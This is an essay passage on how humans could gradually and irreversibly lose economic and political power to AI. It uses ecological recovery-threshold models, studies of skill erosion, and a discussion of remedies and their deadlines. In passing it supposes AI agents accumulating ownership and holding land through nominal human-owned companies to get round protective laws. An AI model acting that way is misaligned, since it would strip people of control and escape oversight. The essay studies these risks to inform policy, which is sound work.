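| Electricity | Bills rise no faster than incomes where companies build many data centres | Bills outpace incomes even after grids expand and fuel prices fall |
| Memory | Prices fall and cheap phones return by 2029 | New factories open but sell nearly all their output to AI companies |
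| Land | Local governments refuse sites and the refusals hold | Homes and farms lose sites despite local objections |
| Hiring | The gap for ages 22 to 25 narrows while firms use more AI | The gap spreads to workers in their thirties |
| Income | Employees' share recovers after allowing for depreciation | Every measure of the labour share falls for several years |
| Ownership | Shares in AI companies stay widely spread and owners take profits out | AI-run companies hold more each year and owners cannot withdraw |

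If memory became cheap in 2028 while AI companies were still buying more of it every year, supply would have caught up with demand. But a price drop caused by investors losing faith in AI would resemble the dry years when the invading grass receded from the Californian serpentine, and the shortage could return with the next boom.

The same applies to hiring. A general economic recovery could bring young people back into occupations exposed to AI for a year or two, even if AI had permanently reduced openings there. It would be more reassuring if the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations closed while employers in both were hiring freely.

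## Whether the loss could be reversed in time

Waiting about three years for better evidence on jobs, electricity and memory is safe only if people could still reverse the loss afterwards. Ecologists can calculate the latest time at which restoring habitat would still save a simple model population.

### Too few left to recover

In the oak model, the wood always fills up again if enough habitat is restored, however late, as long as some oaks are alive, because each surviving oak then produces more than one successor. Many real populations cannot recover like this. Plants that need pollen from a neighbour set little seed when the nearest one is far away, and a few scattered packs of animals may not produce enough young to found new packs.

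In *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration*, Katherine Meyer adds this difficulty to the model. She replaces c, the constant rate at which each plant starts new ones, with

c × p / (a + p)

Here p is again the share of sites that hold a plant, and a is the share at which a plant's rate falls to half of c. With a = 0.1, plants spread at 83% of the full rate when they hold half the sites, but at only 17% when they hold 2% of them. If D is the share of sites destroyed and m the death rate, births and deaths balance at two levels:

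p = ½ [(1 − D − m/c) ± √((1 − D − m/c)² − 4ma/c)]

A healthy population settles at the upper level. The lower level is the recovery threshold, which ecologists call the "Allee threshold". A population below it dies out even if the habitat could support a larger population. If D is greater than 1 − m/c − 2√(ma/c), neither level exists and every population declines towards zero.

Meyer's example uses c = 0.25, a = 0.1 and m = 0.1. The critical level of destruction is then 20%, compared with 60% for oaks that don't need neighbours. Before any destruction, plants hold 52% of the sites. Builders then destroy 25%, which commits the population to extinction. Later, people restore habitat until only 10% remains destroyed. The upper level is then 40% and the recovery threshold is 10%, so the restoration works only if plants still hold more than 10% of the sites.

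The repayment deadline, the latest time at which restoration still works, is therefore the time the population takes to fall from 52% to 10% while a quarter of the sites are destroyed. The equation gives the rate of decline at every level of p. Dividing each small step down by the rate at that level gives the time the step takes, and adding up the steps gives the deadline:

T* = ∫ dp / (rate of decline at p), from p = 0.10 to p = 0.52

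People have 122 time units to restore the habitat before the population can no longer recover, or 122 years for a plant that lives ten years on average. If they restore it after 100 units, plants still hold about 14% of the sites and recover to 40%. If they wait 140 units, plants hold only about 6% of the sites, and the population dies out even though nine-tenths of its habitat is available.

### Slow losses leave more time

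Applying the same formula to other amounts of destruction gives very different deadlines:

| Sites destroyed | Slowest decline before the deadline (per time unit) | Deadline (time units) |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.2% | 349 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 122 |
| 30% | 1.6% | 72 |
| 40% | 3.2% | 41 |

With 21% of the sites destroyed, a survey could easily miss a decline of 0.2%, but people would have 349 time units to act. Meyer finds this "perhaps encouraging", because the losses that are hardest to detect also leave the most time.

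The deadline also depends on how much habitat people restore. If they only reduce destruction from 25% to 19%, the recovery threshold is 16% and they must act within 85 time units. If they restore everything, the threshold falls below 8% and they have 134 time units. Meyer also suggests adding plants from elsewhere, which cannot save the population by itself but gives people more time to restore the habitat.

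For some real plants, there seems to be a lot of time to reverse the loss. Jonason, Ibbe and colleagues (2014), in *Vegetation in clear-cuts depends on previous land use*, surveyed 48 recently felled conifer plantations in Sweden. Half of the sites had included meadows in the 1870s and half had been forest. After at least 80 years under conifers, the former meadows had 35% more species typical of grassland. The plants there had heavier seeds that spread less easily on the wind, which suggests that they had survived in the forest instead of arriving after the felling. However, the former meadows did not have more perennials or more light-loving species, which would also have been signs of survival.

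Meyer's result is less comforting if the cause of the loss keeps growing. Suppose builders destroy 21% of the sites, pause for 50 time units and then increase the destruction to 40%. Only 29 units would then remain, compared with 299 under the first deadline. AI is more like this case, since companies keep releasing better models and building data centres. A slow loss today is therefore weak evidence that people have a long time to respond.

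### What people might be unable to rebuild

The human population, at about eight billion, is far above the size below which it could not recover. A recovery threshold for people would more probably depend on what they can do together. According to Moon and Boudreaux, several theories suggest that once human decision-making has declined past a certain point, people may no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing to reclaim it.

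Teaching a skill can require a minimum number of students because courses have fixed costs. If a training course costs $600,000 a year to run and each student pays $15,000, it needs 40 students. If only 30 enroll, it closes, and those 30 cannot train either. A government could keep the course open by covering the $150,000 annual shortfall, which is usually much easier than finding new teachers once the old ones have retired.

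An institution may reach its threshold while it still has all its legal powers, as in the example of the hospital that could not switch off its AI scheduler without cancelling operations.

Influence is the hardest of these to restore from outside. People need enough votes, money or bargaining power to change the rules, and if they lose those, nobody else is obliged to give them back.

### Do skills fade when AI does the work?

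The best-known evidence comes from doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares only examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

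The fall may have had other causes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may instead have changed their habits.

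The patients also differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma after the software arrived, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. She also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

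A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
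|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. For the experienced doctors, the change in the odds could have been anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so the trial cannot rule out a modest loss. It would also have missed any loss that affected only smaller growths.

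Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once AI is gone. If so, a fall in unaided performance is weak evidence that people have passed a recovery threshold. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

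### Skills that people never learn

Experts who have lost some of a skill may need only practice, but people who never learned it need a teacher. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes several experiments in which AI raised performance without improving learning. In one, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor got practice grades 48% higher than those of students without AI, but did 17% worse in an exam after losing access. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this. In another, 52 software developers learned a new programming library. Those who had AI scored about 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest.

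Some apparent losses of skill may be losses of patience. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, 354 people worked on fractions, some of them with an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Across all the experiments, people who had used AI for about ten minutes solved fewer problems afterwards and gave up more often. Ten minutes is too short to forget arithmetic, so they were probably just annoyed at losing the help.

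AI can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without help. Those who had previously had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. It lasted for participants who had used the assistant to explain ideas, but not for those who had used it to write text. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more motivated ones may have asked for explanations.

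The experiment closest to a real career involved 133 patent lawyers over three months. According to Riva and colleagues, AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, the seniors kept most of their gain, while the juniors showed none on average. If this is typical, a firm's juniors could produce better work every year without becoming able to replace its seniors.

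Most of this evidence covers minutes to weeks, and Riva and colleagues note that researchers have mostly inferred the effects on whole organisations. Nobody has measured how many experts a profession can lose before it can no longer train new ones.

### How one company got its skills back

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company whose accountants had used software for more than a decade to calculate how its equipment lost value each year, a complicated task under Finnish tax rules. In 2015 the company decided to replace the software with a system that left much of the work to people. The balance sheet stopped adding up, and the accountants discovered that nobody had been making an adjustment that the old software had made automatically. They had not asked for the new system to include the adjustment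 because they did not know it existed.

One accountant had forgotten how to do the work by hand, and another had never learned. They recovered by studying the rules, copying the logic of the old software into spreadsheets and writing manuals together. The company also sent them on courses and paid consultants from the firm that had made the software. The study depends mainly on interviews with three employees, but it shows that the loss was reversible because the rules were written down, the old software was still there to copy, and people outside the company still knew how to do the work. If every company had relied on the same software and its makers had forgotten how it worked, the accountants would have had far less to learn from.

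Nobody had noticed the loss while the software was running. A later study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), also found that workers and managers can both fail to notice that skills are disappearing. The accounting manager was pleased that his staff understood their work again, but he still favoured automation because profit margins were so thin.

A shared stock of knowledge could also shrink until it no longer supports recovery. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a model in which people who solve their own problems also add to what everyone knows. For instance, an engineer who fixes a fault may post the solution, but if AI gives her the answer, she posts nothing. As shared knowledge gets worse, so does the AI that relies on it. But knowledge collapses in the model only if people sharply reduce their own efforts once AI meets their immediate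 needs. Professional standards, curiosity or a duty to keep learning could prevent this.

### When the losers have to do the restoring

A forester can wait until the last decade before the deadline and still be as able to restore the wood as she was at the start, because the death of the trees does not weaken her. But people who were losing power to AI agents would have to rescue themselves, and they might lose the ability to do so long before their skills or living standards were beyond recovery.

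In an earlier example, people's share of income began at 90% and shrank by 4% of its size each year, while the economy grew by 6%. Suppose that political influence follows income and that passing a new law requires half of all influence. After about 14 years, people would no longer be able to pass one. Their income would then be about 28% higher than at the start, so they would see little sign of an emergency.

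But people, unlike plants, can act on a forecast, and they can make protective laws hard to repeal. If repeal needed two-thirds of all influence, people in this example could block it until their share fell below a third, after about 24 years. Passing such a law early would gain them ten years, as long as officials and courts still enforced it.

Influence also doesn't have to depend on income. In a democracy, poor people have as many votes as rich people, and several US states have banned legal personhood for AI before any AI agent could claim it. But a law passed before the evidence is clear may give up some of AI's benefits to prevent a loss that would never have happened. An entrenched law would make that mistake harder to correct.

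People have recovered from a long period of relative loss before without acting in advance. Irwin, Wu and Barez describe "Engel's Pause" in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a period from about 1790 to 1830 when British wages stagnated although output per worker rose rapidly. Displaced workers eventually found jobs in the factories that had replaced them. This is evidence that even four decades of relative loss need not be permanent. However, the factories needed workers, and a similar recovery would be much less likely if AI could do both the old jobs and the new ones.

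### Remedies and their deadlines

Korinek lists three policies for an economy in which people and machines compete for scarce resources: a guaranteed subsistence income, property reserved for people, and steering technological progress. He does not say how late each could be adopted and still work. The order in this table is an inference from what each policy needs to succeed. The table also includes two other proposals.

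| Remedy | What it protects | Probable last chance |
|---|---|---|
| Steering technology | Demand for people's work | Before companies adopt AI that replaces it |
| Reserving property | Rent and bargaining power | Before people sell the property |
| Taxing AI use | Government revenue | While people still buy most of what AI produces |
| Practising without AI | The ability to take decisions back | While experts can still teach |
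| Guaranteed subsistence | Food, housing and other essentials | While a government can still make the owners of resources pay |

Steering technology means encouraging inventions that make workers more useful rather than ones that replace them. INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* contrasts driverless vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with headsets that guide less skilled workers through complex tasks. The policy has to come early because it is much easier to influence what companies develop than to make them give up a cheaper technology that already works.

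A tool that helps workers today may still leave them less able to manage without it. Step-by-step instructions could have the same effect as a tutor that gives solutions. But this is not certain. Riva and colleagues describe a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant helped the least skilled most, and the agents kept part of their gains when the system went down. Governments that wanted to preserve skills would need to test workers both with and without the tool.

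In the worked example, 278 people sold nine-tenths of their land to machines. Reserving property for people would have prevented the sale. A government would only have had to forbid it beforehand. Once the payments had ended, the government would have had to buy the land back or seize it. People could not have bought it back themselves, because their income was by then only a fifth of what they needed.

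Under such a law, people could still lease land to machines and live on the rent. But the law would also block sales that were in the seller's interest. And it would have to apply based on who controlled the property, not just who legally owned the company holding it, or AI agents could hold land through companies that people owned only on paper.

**Taxes on AI use** would replace some of the money governments now collect from wages. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage tax to the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Data centre operators would check how many tokens each AI company had sold. A country could tax the AI its people used even if the model ran abroad, so poorer countries without data centres would also receive revenue.

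The proposal by Irwin and colleagues has a serious gap. To avoid discouraging investment, it would tax only final consumers and exempt AI services sold between businesses. Suppose a firm replaces an analyst, whose pay brings the government $15,000 a year in taxes, with an AI system that costs $10,000. A 10% tax on that system would raise only $1,000, and under the exemption it would raise nothing. A higher tax on consumer purchases could make up the difference, but companies that run their own models would be harder to monitor.

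Irwin and colleagues also limit their proposal to an economy in which people are still the main consumers. They say that if AI agents came to produce and consume most goods themselves, governments would instead have to decide how much of AI's capital to take. A tax on human customers therefore has to be in place well before AI agents control most spending.

Keeping people able to take decisions back from AI takes regular effort. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they needed to, and keep the expertise and institutional knowledge to do it. Riva and colleagues suggest asking whether teams would perform as well during a week without their AI assistant as they did before they had it. An organisation could test this by switching the assistant off for a week.

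Having some employees regularly work without AI need not reduce output much. Suppose AI doubles each employee's output, and five people in a firm of 100 work without it one day a week. Those five produce 10% less, and the firm produces 0.5% less. But some unaided practice may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and if AI caused the fall in their results, that practice did not prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

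**A guaranteed subsistence income** could work much later than the others, at least economically. In the worked example, suppose machines already own all the land but a government guarantees 100 people the 0.1 units each that they need. Output is then 90 units, with 8,000 machines at work. People earn about 0.006 each in wages, so taxes have to provide the other 0.094 each, or about a tenth of output in total. This would cost less if technology made food and housing cheaper, as Korinek expects it might.

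The guarantee would be hard to enforce. Without it, the same economy would produce 100 units and run 10,000 machines, so whoever controlled the machines would have a reason to end the guarantee. People would then have no land and would earn about a twentieth of what they need. Reserving even a small part of the land for them would give them some protection if the payments stopped, but they would have to reserve it while they still had land.
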